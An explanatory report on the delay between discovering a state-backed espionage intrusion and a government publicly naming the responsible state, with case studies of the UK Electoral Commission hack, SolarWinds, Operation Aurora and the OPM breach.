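# How long governments take to name the state behind a major espionage intrusion

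## What public attribution is and when the clock starts

Public attribution means openly saying who was behind a cyber operation. The US Department of Justice first named another state's hackers this way in 2014, when it charged five members of the Chinese military with spying on American companies, and more governments have taken up the practice since. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023), a study for a German think tank, counts 164 such statements by four countries: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. Months or years can pass between the day hackers enter a network and the day a government names the country they worked for, and the length of the delay depends on which day the count starts.

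This report covers espionage intrusions, meaning unauthorised access to a computer network, by or for a state, mainly to steal information. The hackers get in through an unpatched flaw or with a stolen or guessed password. They leave themselves a way to return, often a web shell (a small script on a server that takes commands over the web), and they read mail and copy files for as long as nobody notices. Unlike ransomware criminals, who must make themselves known to collect a ransom, spies can stay hidden, so the victim tends to find them late and by accident, and even then does not know who they are.

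### From forensic traces to a public accusation

Technical attribution means using forensic traces, such as the malware, the servers it contacted and the operators' working habits, to link an intrusion to a known group of hackers. Security companies do this routinely and publish the results. Often this identifies only a group with an industry label such as APT31 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"), and linking that group to a government takes further evidence.

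Governments can gather that evidence because they have intelligence as well as forensics. Egloff, in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, calls this work "sense-making" and distinguishes it from "meaning-making", the deliberate effort to influence how others interpret an intrusion. A government can complete its sense-making without ever attempting meaning-making. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, describe what a government can do with its private conclusion: tell the public, tell the adversary in private, or keep the knowledge inside government and perhaps among partners. Telling the adversary in private might mean summoning an ambassador or delivering a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest.

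Britain has described how a case passes from analysts to ministers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, first writes an assessment of who was responsible, which opens with its key judgements and a statement of confidence. Ministers then decide case by case whether to attribute the intrusion publicly, which the UK Government treats as "a sovereign political decision". They weigh relations with the state in question, the effects on the victim and any criminal investigation, and Britain's freedom to run its own cyber operations.

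Governments can name the state behind an attack later than security companies do. In 2022, hackers disabled modems belonging to the satellite company Viasat an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. (This was sabotage rather than espionage.) The security company SentinelLabs pointed to Russia in March, and the UK, the US and the EU did so in May. Officials quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government* (2022) attributed the difference to the British agencies' threshold of "almost certain", which for them means 95 to 100 per cent. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said this implied a much deeper understanding of the attacker, including its motivation and intent.

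Official public attribution is the last step. Rupp and Paulus, who call it "official public political attribution", define it as a government body's "public disclosure of information tying cyber operations to another state through official channels". Under their definition, Scott Morrison's statement as Australia's prime minister that a "sophisticated state-based cyber actor" was targeting Australian organisations does not count, because he named no state. A news report in which five unnamed people describe the findings of an investigation does not count either, because a government could use such reports to make accusations that it never has to stand behind. Indictments and technical advisories count if they name the state. Blaming hackers outside government also counts if they act under a state's direction or control.

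The delay can be measured only in cases that end in a public naming. Rupp and Paulus think public attributions are probably a small part of all the attributions governments make. Any average of the known delays therefore leaves out cases where a government reached a conclusion and kept it to itself.

### The points on the timeline

A fully documented case has up to six dates.

- First access is the earliest day on which the hackers were inside the network.
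- Discovery is the day on which the victim, a security company or a government first detects the intrusion.
- Disclosure is the day on which the public learns that it happened, with or without a culprit.
- Unofficial attribution is blame that comes from unnamed officials, or from an official who speaks without a formal government finding.
- Official public attribution is the day on which a government names another state through an official channel.
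- A joint statement is an attribution that several governments issue together, or on the same day by arrangement.

Unless another start is stated, the attribution lag is the time from an intrusion's discovery to its official public attribution. It starts at discovery because no government can investigate an intrusion that nobody has noticed. The time before discovery reflects how well the hackers hid and how poorly the victim monitored for intrusions.

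The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research database, starts the clock earlier. Its codebook (EuRepoC, 2023) dates an incident from the earliest access to the network, or even from the attempt, so the count for a phishing email begins when the message arrives. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* measures from that day to each public attribution. It includes companies' technical reports and hackers' own claims of responsibility, which helps explain why most of its attributions fall within four months. A newspaper reader can only count from disclosure. All three measures are legitimate, and they can differ by years on the same case.

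### The Electoral Commission, 2021 to 2024

The UK Electoral Commission oversees elections and regulates political finance. On 24 August 2021 an intruder got into its email server through a chain of flaws in Microsoft Exchange known as ProxyShell. Patches had been available since the spring, but the Commission had no proper routine for installing them. The intruder left a web shell and returned to it in September 2021 and in June and August 2022. A second intruder used the same flaws on 3 October 2021. These dates come from the *Reprimand* that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, issued to the Commission in 2024.

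On 28 October 2021 an employee reported that the server was sending spam. A scan found malware, and the Commission shut the server down, cleaned it, restarted it and told the NCSC. The NCSC thought the incident resembled activity that Microsoft had described that March, and it strongly recommended a wider investigation by an accredited company. The Commission judged the incident to be isolated and was close to moving its systems to the cloud, so it did little more to the old servers. By March 2022 intruders had installed backdoors on them.

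The Electoral Commission says it first identified the attack in October 2022, and the BBC's *It's taken three years to recover from China hack, election watchdog says* reports that this happened during an upgrade of the password system. The spam found a year earlier also fits the definition of discovery, since somebody did detect an intruder on the server. But spam is unusual for espionage, and the ICO lists it as a third cluster of activity, separate from the other two. Nothing public connects it to the hackers whom the government later blamed. October 2022 is therefore the fairer start for judging how fast the government worked, and the attribution lag for this case is counted from then. The earlier date is better for judging how long the Commission went without acting on a warning.

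The public learned of the Electoral Commission hack on 8 August 2023, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Electoral Commission falls victim to cyber-attack*. The hackers had been able to access copies of the electoral registers, which held the names and addresses of about 40 million people. The work that the Commission said delayed its announcement did not require knowing who the intruders were. ACS's *40m voters in dark over cyber attack* reports that the Commission said it first had to remove them, assess the damage, consult the NCSC and the ICO, and add new security measures.

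Unofficial attribution came almost at once and pointed to Russia. Forrest's *Russians blamed for shock cyber attack hitting millions of UK voters* relayed reports in The Times and The Telegraph that the intelligence services had found evidence of a Russian link. Two retired spy chiefs, Sir David Omand of GCHQ and Sir Richard Dearlove of MI6, also considered Russia the most likely culprit, though both were reasoning from past Russian behaviour. The government's eventual statement named only China. The press reports may have described a different intruder, since there were three clusters of activity on one server.

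That statement came on 25 March 2024. In the UK Government's *UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity*, the NCSC assessed that a Chinese state-affiliated entity had "highly likely" compromised the Commission's systems. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Parliament the same day, without that qualifier, that Chinese state-affiliated actors were responsible. The Chinese embassy called the accusation slander.

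The count to 25 March 2024 comes out like this:

| Starting point | First day | Days | Roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First access | 24 August 2021 | 944 | 31 months |
| First alert | 28 October 2021 | 879 | 29 months |
| Discovery, by the Commission's account | October 2022 | 511 to 541, depending on the day | 17 to 18 months |
| Disclosure | 8 August 2023 | 230 | 7½ months |

The first alert came 65 days after the intruders first gained access, and the Commission took roughly another year to understand what it had found. It then took nine or ten months to tell the public, longer than the government took after that to name China.

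Even the count in the first row is uncertain. In its background notes, the government dates the Chinese compromise from "late 2021", which doesn't fit August well. If the government meant the second intruder, first access moves to 3 October and the count drops to 904 days. The ICO does not settle which intruder was Chinese, because it calls all the attackers unknown.

The accusation was also less specific than the day's headlines suggested. Britain blamed China for the Commission intrusion but did not name the unit responsible. The sanctions it imposed on one company and two individuals were for a separate campaign, in which APT31 had probed the accounts of members of Parliament. Britain did not accuse those it sanctioned of breaking into the Commission. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, complained in RUSI's *Western governments struggle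 to coordinate response to Chinese hacking* (2024) that the government had "conflated two separate issues".

### Four stages that overlap

Members of Parliament counted from the attacks themselves, which gives the longest delay. In the debate on Dowden's statement, recorded in the House of Commons' *Cyber-security and UK Democracy* (2024), one complained that the attacks were nearly three years old and asked whether the House would hear in 2027 about an attack happening that day. Dowden answered that naming a hostile state required extensive work by the intelligence agencies, "fine judgments", and work with allies. In a later exchange, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Oliver Dowden and Alec Shelbrooke* (2024), he added that acknowledging an attack, as the Commission had done, is different from attributing it, which takes longer.

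Dowden's answer covers three of the four stages that follow discovery. The first is the finding, when analysts reach a conclusion they are confident in. The second is the decision whether to say anything in public. The third, which Dowden did not mention, is the choice of channel: a ministerial statement, an indictment, sanctions or a technical advisory. The fourth is the coalition, when the government lines up allies to speak with it. Here the US imposed matching sanctions the same day, the Australian Government's *Cyber targeting of UK democratic institutions* (2024) followed on 26 March, and the British notes list 16 supportive statements in all. Because Britain made the accusation and the others backed it, this is a borderline case of a joint statement.

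The stages overlap, so adding their four lengths would count some weeks twice. Dowden said the basis for his statement had been "painstakingly put together by our allies and our security agencies", so the allies contributed to the finding as well as the coalition. The decision and the channel are just as hard to separate, because one factor British ministers weigh is the effect on a criminal investigation, and that effect depends on whether they plan a statement or an indictment.

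Outsiders can rarely tell when one stage ends and the next begins. The British announcement, for example, does not date the NCSC's assessment. The agency may have reached "highly likely" within weeks of October 2022, with ministers taking more than a year to act on it, or it may have reached that judgement only shortly before the announcement.

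## From evidence to a confident finding: SolarWinds, 2020 to 2021

The SolarWinds case shows more of the finding stage than the Electoral Commission case does, because American officials repeatedly reported their progress in public. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Hackers put malicious code into an Orion update, and roughly 18,000 customers downloaded it. US agencies first issued a joint statement pointing to Russia 28 days after the first public sign of trouble, and the US government named the Russian intelligence service responsible 128 days after that first sign.

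### How investigators build a finding

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), an overview for members of the US Congress, describes the usual order of an investigation. Investigators first examine the tradecraft (the hackers' techniques and habits), any malware, and features of the attack such as whether it recorded keystrokes. Then they look for the infrastructure, such as the servers that sent commands to the malware. They add what is known about intent, such as why anyone would pick this victim, and whatever security companies, think tanks and the press have published. Finally, they test rival explanations and state how confident they are in the one that remains.

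Much of attribution is comparison with old cases. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, explains that if the methods match those of an earlier incident that has already been attributed, investigators may conclude that the same hackers are responsible. This can be quick, but a mistake in the earlier attribution carries over into the new one.

Tracing the machines is slower. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, describes an invented case in which someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Investigators examine it and find the internet address of another computer in Arkansas. They have to subpoena the internet provider to learn that the owner is Karen, who is eighty-four. The provider may not know, because some providers keep logs only briefly and others put many customers behind a single address. If it does, the investigators get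 a search warrant for Karen's computer and find malware that contacts an address in Greece. They then need help from a foreign government, or they have to hack into the next machine themselves. They have to repeat this work at every hop, and the trail can stop.

In Lin's story, the person at the Greek keyboard is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's boss is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service, the FSB. Lin distinguishes between the machine, the person who started the intrusion and the party ultimately responsible, and argues that which of these a government needs to identify depends on what it wants to do. It can block the traffic once it has identified the machine, but to blame a state it must identify the responsible party, and forensic traces alone are not enough for that. They cannot even prove that George was typing, since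 someone else may have stolen his password.

Tracing intruders was slow work from the start. In 1986 Cliff Stoll, a system administrator at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, noticed intruders copying data. According to *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study that Microsoft paid for, Stoll worked for months with telephone companies and with police in the United States and West Germany before the authorities caught the intruders.

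Intelligence agencies can overcome some of these obstacles with signals intelligence (intercepted communications), which security companies usually lack. A government that suspects a particular state can search the intelligence it already holds for supporting evidence. It can also collect new intelligence on that state through spies and intercepts. Searching is presumably faster, because new collection depends on the suspects doing or saying something that gives them away.

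Some of the most useful evidence comes from work done years before the intrusion. In Lin's example, a US agency had long been inside a private Chinese hackers' forum, where George had asked about security at the San Francisco site. Lin also mentions a real case, the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which sensors already in place reportedly helped the US attribute the attack to North Korea. A short attribution lag can therefore depend on years of earlier work that the lag doesn't include.

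Davis and colleagues do not think secret intelligence is always necessary, and cite private investigations that succeeded without it. But they warn that even a well-resourced investigation may not reach a high-confidence finding promptly.

### The three confidence levels

The Congressional Research Service takes its definitions from a 2018 guide by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies:

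- **High confidence:** investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the accused party is responsible, and see no viable alternative.
- **Moderate confidence:** the evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible.
- **Low confidence:** the evidence points to a particular actor, but there are significant gaps in the information.

These definitions contain no percentages, unlike the British definition of "almost certain". The phrases come from American courtrooms, where "beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard for a criminal conviction, but here the investigators apply them to their own evidence and no judge checks the result. Davis and colleagues found that the investigators of major attacks had no standard method or common measure of confidence.

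A word like "likely" tells the reader how probable a conclusion is, and a government can use it without stating a confidence level. The United States used the word this way for SolarWinds in January 2021, then dropped it in April and gave a confidence level. Rupp and Paulus found that governments included either kind of wording in only a few of their public attributions, so the public can rarely see a finding become firmer like this.

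The April announcement also shows how the government used a weaker finding. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), officials gave an assessment that Russian intelligence officers had encouraged Taliban attacks on coalition troops in Afghanistan. The agencies had only "low to moderate confidence" in this, partly because it relied on what detainees had said. Officials published the assessment anyway, but told reporters that the day's sanctions were for SolarWinds and election interference, not the Afghan reports. Nobody stated a rule that sanctions need high confidence, but the level of confidence does seem to have mattered.

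### From FireEye's breach to the naming of the SVR

On 8 December 2020 FireEye, an American security company, announced that hackers working for a state had broken into its network and stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. FireEye must have detected the breach before announcing it, so 8 December is the latest possible day of discovery and any count from that date is a minimum. On 13 December it disclosed that the hackers were getting into their victims through the Orion update.

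Tucker and Bajak (2021), in *Hack of federal agencies 'likely Russian in origin,' say security agencies*, reported that the hackers had been inside government and company networks for at least seven months. A FireEye executive described them as state-backed. On 16 December 2020 the FBI, ODNI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced a joint group to run the response. In their statement, reproduced by Marañon (2020) in *Document*, the agencies said they had become aware of the campaign over "the past several days".

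Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, soon blamed Russia, telling a radio host on 18 December that "we can say pretty clearly that it was the Russians". According to Axios' *Pompeo says Russia is "pretty clearly" behind cyberattack on U.S* (2020), he was the first Trump administration official to make the link in public. The attribution was still unofficial, and Fortune (2020) quotes Pompeo adding that officials were "still unpacking precisely what it is".

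The same day, White House officials had a formal statement ready that called Russia "the main actor", but they were ordered not to release it, according to an Associated Press report cited in Axios' *Blame game begins over massive SolarWinds hack* (2020). On 19 December President Trump suggested on Twitter, without offering evidence, that China might be responsible.

Axios reported that by 21 December officials and outside experts broadly agreed that the hackers were Cozy Bear, also known as APT29, a group that belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Nakashima reported in January, in *Russia is 'likely' behind ongoing cyber hacks of federal agencies*, that US officials had been privately blaming the SVR for weeks. So within a fortnight of FireEye's announcement, people in government were already blaming the agency that the United States would formally name in April.

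The FBI, CISA, ODNI and the National Security Agency (NSA) first jointly assigned blame on 5 January 2021. In CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), they attributed "most or all" of the recent compromises to an actor "likely Russian in origin" and described the operation as intelligence gathering. They gave no confidence level, and the FBI was still analysing evidence "to determine further attribution". Sanger and Barnes (2021), in *Hacking 'Likely' Came From Russia, U.S. Says in Belated Official Statement*, noted that the statement did not mention President Putin or the SVR.

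This announcement did not clearly name a state, because hackers of Russian origin need not work for the Russian government, although it is hard to think who else would want to gather intelligence on this scale. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it "a tentative attribution" in his office's *Statement of Sen. Warner on FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA Announcement* (2021), and complained that even this had taken over three weeks. His label seems right, and a full official attribution had still not been made.

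On 15 April 2021, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), the Biden administration formally named the SVR as the perpetrator and said the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the finding. The same day, it announced sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff. Officials described the finding to reporters as an update to the January assessment. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) adds that the SVR had stolen testing tools from an American security company, which it did not name but whose description fits FireEye.

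| Date | Event | Days since 8 December 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 December 2020 | FireEye discloses its own breach | 0 |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye discloses the Orion compromise | 5 |
| 18 December 2020 | Pompeo blames Russia on the radio | 10 |
| 5 January 2021 | Four agencies: "likely Russian in origin" | 28 |
| 20 January 2021 | President Biden takes office | 43 |
| 17 February 2021 | White House: study of who is responsible not complete | 71 |
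| 15 April 2021 | United States names the SVR, with high confidence | 128 |

The attribution lag is therefore at least 128 days, or a little over four months. It is 123 days if counted from the disclosure of the Orion compromise, and at least eleven months if counted from first access, because the hackers went undetected for at least seven months.

### Where the 128 days went

After ten days of investigation, the secretary of state blamed Russia and the White House drafted a statement doing the same. The 18-day delay before the joint statement of 5 January looks mostly political. Sanger and Barnes reported that the January wording was very similar to a statement the White House had been preparing nearly two weeks earlier. The White House pulled that statement after Trump angrily told intelligence briefers that they had no evidence against Russia. (The Associated Press dates the shelved statement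 to 18 December, more than two weeks before the joint one, so either one of the dates is imprecise or there were two drafts.) If the wording barely changed, the agencies probably weren't waiting for new evidence. Still, Tucker and Bajak could not establish why the joint statement came out when it did.

The remaining 100 days are harder to divide, and officials did say during them that the evidence was unfinished. On 17 February Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, told reporters that the intelligence agencies were still studying who was responsible and that, until they finished, "likely of Russian origin" would remain the official wording. She also explained why the work was slow, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). The hackers launched the operation from inside the United States, and US intelligence agencies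 have almost no view of private American networks. Laws and habits limited what the government could see even on its own networks. Companies faced legal barriers to sharing what they knew, and the hackers had done their best to hide their tracks.

Asked about understanding the full scope of the compromise, which by then covered nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, Neuberger estimated that the investigation would take several more months. Identifying the culprit is a separate problem, even if the same logs help with both, so we can't infer from her estimate when the US would name anyone.

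Two days later Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was asked about the "likely" Russian wording and said "We believe we can go further than that", Business Insider reported. On 21 February he told CBS News (*Transcript*, 2021) that the administration had asked the intelligence agencies to "sharpen the attribution" it had inherited, and he promised a response in "weeks, not months". The response came 53 days later.

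The study was therefore still open on day 71, and it closed at some point in the 57 days that followed. None of these officials dated its end. Several things suggest that the sanctions had become the slower part by then, though this is inference:

- Discussions about a response were already under way on 17 February. Neuberger added that officials were looking at Russia's other cyber activity too, which made for a larger package.
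- The April package rested on a new executive order. It restricted US purchases of Russian government debt, punished interference in the 2020 election and, together with allies, added sanctions over Crimea. None of this was necessary for naming the SVR, but all of it had to be ready on the same day.
- The administration had "foreshadowed" the sanctions for weeks, in the words of an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2021). Biden also told Putin earlier that week that a response was coming.

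The remaining possible explanation is the change of administration. It certainly hampered the response at the start. A letter of 9 February to four agency heads, published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2021), described the response so far as lacking leadership and coordination. But the change of administration is a poor explanation for a delay that lasted until mid-April. On 2 March, 41 days after taking office, the new administration announced measures with its allies over the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, so it could already run a coordinated action against Russia. The comparison is not exact, because the poisoning dated from August 2020 and the investigation of it had started much earlier.

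There is a reasonable case that gathering evidence took up most of the time. The agencies went from identifying a probable country of origin, with no stated level of confidence, to naming a specific service with the highest level. Sanger and Barnes recalled that after the Russian interference in the 2016 election, it also took months to trace the attacks to Putin's orders. But the extra work on SolarWinds did not change the answer that officials had been giving privately since December. It made them more certain, which matters a good deal to a government about to impose penalties. Governments can also have reasons to wait that are unrelated to evidence.

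Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the evidence, because neither the January statement nor the April fact sheet explains what linked the SVR to the intrusion. Ben Buchanan, a cyberespionage specialist at Georgetown University, told Tucker and Bajak that the government must have had some evidence, because several agencies had jointly issued the January statement.

### What makes a finding faster or slower

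Knowing the hackers from earlier intrusions helps investigators most. Officials could hardly have settled on Cozy Bear within two weeks if the SolarWinds hackers had been entirely new to them. Investigators sometimes set up a honeypot, a decoy system that records what intruders do, so that they can recognise the same hackers later.

Reused tools and servers help identify an attacker only if few groups use them. In Lin's example, historical records show that both Chinese and Romanian hackers have often worked from the Greek address, so investigators cannot use it to distinguish between them. The malware on Karen's computer makes the Chinese hackers more likely, because mainly Chinese hackers have used it in the past. If many groups shared the malware, investigators would have to rely on intent or intelligence instead.

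To avoid being identified, capable hackers develop new techniques, set up fresh infrastructure for each attack, disguise their activity as legitimate and delete the records of what they did, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some also plant clues that point to somebody else. The SolarWinds intrusion had several of these features. An update from a trusted supplier looks legitimate to the customer who installs it, and operating from inside the United States kept the hackers away from the places where American intelligence looks hardest.

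Time spent undetected also slows the investigation. Lin points out that investigating becomes much more difficult when people notice the clues only long afterwards. An internet provider that keeps its address logs for a few weeks will have lost the early ones after seven months or more. The number of victims probably both helped and hindered the investigation. Investigators had many traces to compare from nine agencies and a hundred companies, but those traces were on the networks of a hundred-odd separate owners, and the government needed many of those owners to cooperate before it could look.

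## Why governments that know may stay silent: Aurora and the OPM breach

The United States formally blamed Russia for SolarWinds after about four months. After two earlier intrusions, US officials pointed to China but made no formal accusation at the time. The first was the 2009 attack on Google that became known as Operation Aurora. The second, which became public in 2015, was the theft of personnel files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency.

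### Aurora, 2009 to 2010

In mid-December 2009 Google detected intruders in its corporate network. It announced this about four weeks later, on 12 January, in the blog post *A new approach to China* (2010). The intruders had stolen intellectual property and attacked at least twenty other large companies. According to Krebs on Security's *Hack against Google prompts search giant to stop censoring Chinese search results* (2010), they also wanted access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google said it would stop censoring its search results on behalf of the Chinese government and might leave China.

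Google wrote that the attack had originated "from China", without saying who was responsible. The first joint US statement on SolarWinds did the same for Russia eleven years later. Still, few readers can have doubted whom Google suspected, because it responded to the attack by defying the Chinese government over censorship.

On 21 January, nine days after the post, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton gave a speech on internet freedom in which she asked the Chinese authorities for a "thorough review" of the intrusions and said that the results should be transparent. eWeek's *Clinton Pushes Cyber-security in Wake of Google Attacks* noted that she avoided blaming the Chinese government directly, and MIT Technology Review's *Clinton pressures China over Google attack* noted that she avoided mentioning China at all for much of the speech. Asking China to investigate was a polite way to show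 suspicion while leaving it a way to avoid blame.

China objected anyway. The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Ma Zhaoxu said that Clinton's criticism of Chinese internet policy contradicted the facts and harmed relations between the two countries (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu's Remarks on China-related Speech*, 2010).

The US government appears never to have followed the speech with a formal accusation. Lu Chuanying, a scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, describes a February 2013 report by the American security company Mandiant as perhaps the earliest high-profile case of public attribution between the United States and China (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022, *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*). That report came three years after Google's post. Without a formal accusation, Aurora has no attribution lag to measure,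 although nearly seventeen years have passed since Google found the intruders.

### OPM, 2015 to 2018

OPM held data on more than 22 million Americans. Defense One's March 2017 article *The Cyberwar Information Gap* reports that hackers got into two of the agency's database systems in May and October 2014. OPM discovered the October break-in in April 2015 and the earlier one that May. It told the public in June.

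On 25 June 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the OPM breach. He added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that the United States would not hesitate if it had the same opportunity. This was unofficial attribution, since Clapper was speaking off the cuff and the government had published no finding.

In July the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration had decided not to blame China publicly, partly because officials did not want to reveal their evidence. However, Defense One notes that senior members of Congress consistently blamed China. The government had still issued no formal statement by March 2017.

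In August 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese citizen, in Los Angeles. Prosecutors accused him of supplying hackers with Sakula, a rare kind of malware that investigators had also linked to the OPM breach. The charges concerned attacks on American companies and did not mention OPM. In September 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, presented a new cyber strategy to reporters and cited OPM, without qualification, as a case of Chinese hacking.

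| Event | Date | Months since April 2015 | Did it name China for the OPM breach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPM tells the public | June 2015 | 2 | No |
| Clapper's remark | 25 June 2015 | 2 | As a suspect |
| Yu's arrest | August 2017 | 28 | No |
| Bolton's briefing | September 2018 | 41 | Yes, in passing |

The lag is two months if Clapper's remark counts and 41 months if only Bolton's does. If attribution requires a published finding, like the one on SolarWinds in April 2021, even Bolton's statement does not end the count. Forty-one months seems the best answer, because Bolton spoke at a White House briefing, which is an official channel, as Rupp and Paulus's definition requires. Clapper was also in office when he spoke, but he named only a suspect, someone the government had not yet decided to accuse. For newspaper readers who only wanted to know who had probably done it, though, the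 wait was two months.

### Doubt and secrecy

In a chapter for Levite and colleagues, Jon Bateman, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists twelve reasons not to attribute an intrusion publicly, in what he calls very rough order of importance. The first is that the government is not confident enough, and the second is that it could lose intelligence sources and methods.

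Lack of confidence may well explain the early silence on Aurora. Clinton spoke nine days after Google's post, and nothing public shows that US intelligence agencies had reached their own conclusion by then. Tracing the hackers to China would not have been enough to establish its government's responsibility. Egloff and Smeets reproduce a scale by the researcher Jason Healey with ten degrees of state responsibility, from a government that conducts the operation with its own forces, through one that encourages or ignores independent hackers, to one that would help stop them. The less control a government had, the harder it is to accuse and the more easily it can deny involvement. But these doubts should shrink with time, and the United States has had a long time to resolve them.

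Within months, doubt was no longer a good explanation for the government's silence about the OPM breach. In June 2015, the phrase "leading suspect" still left room for error. By July, officials were reportedly worried about revealing the evidence, so they must have had some. Three years later, Bolton did not mention any new discovery.

Bateman found no public attribution by the US government that anyone later proved wrong. This suggests the agencies are careful, although outsiders would struggle to expose a mistake when the evidence is secret.

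Governments also wait when they have no doubt who was responsible. On 13 April 2018, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, in a car containing equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Dutch government announced this on 4 October, 174 days later, with photographs of the equipment, copies of the men's passports and a taxi receipt for the ride from their barracks to Moscow airport. Egloff and Smeets point out that nothing had leaked in the meantime, so the Dutch could choose their moment and coordinate with other countries. The Dutch also risked little intelligence by going public. If they had learned of the plan by hacking Russian military intelligence, they would have found it much harder to present the case so publicly.

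Protecting sources is the only motive for silence on OPM that officials reportedly gave. Even an accusation without evidence reveals to the accused state that someone could see what it was doing. But this motive explains withholding evidence better than it explains withholding the state's name. In 2021 the US government named Russia's foreign intelligence service for SolarWinds without publishing its proof, and it could have done the same with China in 2015. If a source was too valuable to risk in 2015, Bolton's remark should also have worried the agencies, unless the source had stopped providing information by then.

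Google had less to protect, because it had found the intruders in its own network.

A related motive is to keep watching the hackers. Levite and Lee, in another chapter of the Carnegie volume, note that a government may want to track hackers who don't know they have been noticed, feed them false information or let them grow careless. Egloff and Smeets accordingly expect a government to go public only after it has learned as much as it can. This is a good reason to hide an intrusion, but the hackers know they have been noticed once the victim announces it, as Google did after four weeks and OPM after about two months. After that, the only access left to protect would have been inside the hackers' own systems, and nobody outside government can say whether the United States had any.

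Going public can even produce intelligence. According to Egloff and Smeets, a government that is ready to watch may learn more about the hackers as they rush to clean up and find out what gave them away.

### Spying that the accuser also does

A government may also stay silent about a kind of spying it does itself. The OPM files were an ordinary target for an intelligence service, and the United States collects such material too. Clapper's "salute" is the clearest evidence for this reason. In his memoir, which Bateman quotes from Egloff, he wrote that China had hurt the country badly without going beyond what states do when they spy.

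A government that wants to establish which kinds of hacking are unacceptable gains little from complaining about a kind that it practises. Egloff and Smeets make this point about espionage in general, which every country outlaws at home but international law barely addresses in peacetime. They advise governments that want to set norms to start with something else, such as industrial espionage or disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure. Bateman adds that naming foreign hackers gives other countries a precedent for naming American ones, and that condemning some operations could seem to approve the rest.

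This reason fits Aurora much less well. The intruders stole intellectual property from companies and went after activists' email, and Washington objected to both. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with commercial theft. If the United States had applied a consistent rule, it would have been more willing to name China for Aurora than for OPM, but it never named China for Aurora.

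By 2021, the US government was less reluctant to blame other states for spying than it had been in 2015. The White House blamed Russia for SolarWinds, another case of intelligence gathering, without alleging that Russia had broken any international principle. Bateman explains that Washington now attributes some operations simply because it considers them hostile and wants to deter them.

### Diplomacy, and having nothing ready to do

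Relations between Washington and Beijing were tense in the summer of 2015, and President Xi Jinping was due to visit in September. Xu Manshu, another scholar at the Shanghai institutes, describes the preparations for the visit in Levite and colleagues. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, went to China at the end of August. Xi's envoy Meng Jianzhu arrived in the United States on 9 September, and two days later the two sides said they had reached an "important consensus" on cybersecurity. On 25 September Xi and Obama announced that they had agreed that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its companies.

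A formal accusation over OPM would have come during this period. The timing makes it plausible, but does not prove, that officials kept quiet for the sake of the summit.

Diplomacy can also be a reason to accuse a state publicly. The Justice Department unsealed its 2014 charges during preparations for an earlier meeting between the two presidents, and Egloff and Smeets think this gave the American side leverage and moved cybersecurity up the agenda. Washington may have handled the OPM breach differently because it wanted something different from China in each case. It wanted China to stop stealing trade secrets, and an accusation added pressure. But it was not going to give up spying on foreign governments, so it could hardly ask China to do so, and an accusation over OPM would have gained nothing in the negotiations. The agreement did not restrict that kind of espionage.

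After Aurora, Washington avoided naming the Chinese government, but Beijing protested the next day anyway, so the silence earned little goodwill. By the time Bolton spoke in 2018, relations with China had deteriorated, and one more complaint about an old breach would have done little further harm.

The remaining reason is that an accusation creates an expectation of punishment. Levite and Lee observe that when Western governments name a culprit, they feel obliged to release some details and respond, and they must also admit that someone got into a sensitive network. They therefore often say that a state was responsible without saying which, even when they know. This gives them time to choose a response or try quiet diplomacy. Bateman adds the fear that naming a culprit will make the public demand harsher retaliation than the government wants.

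In 2010 the United States had few ways to respond to Aurora, since its first charges against a foreign state's hackers were still four years away. It had more options after the OPM breach, but it would have been punishing China for something its own intelligence chief had half admired. Bolton could name China in 2018 partly because, three years after the theft, hardly anyone still expected a response.

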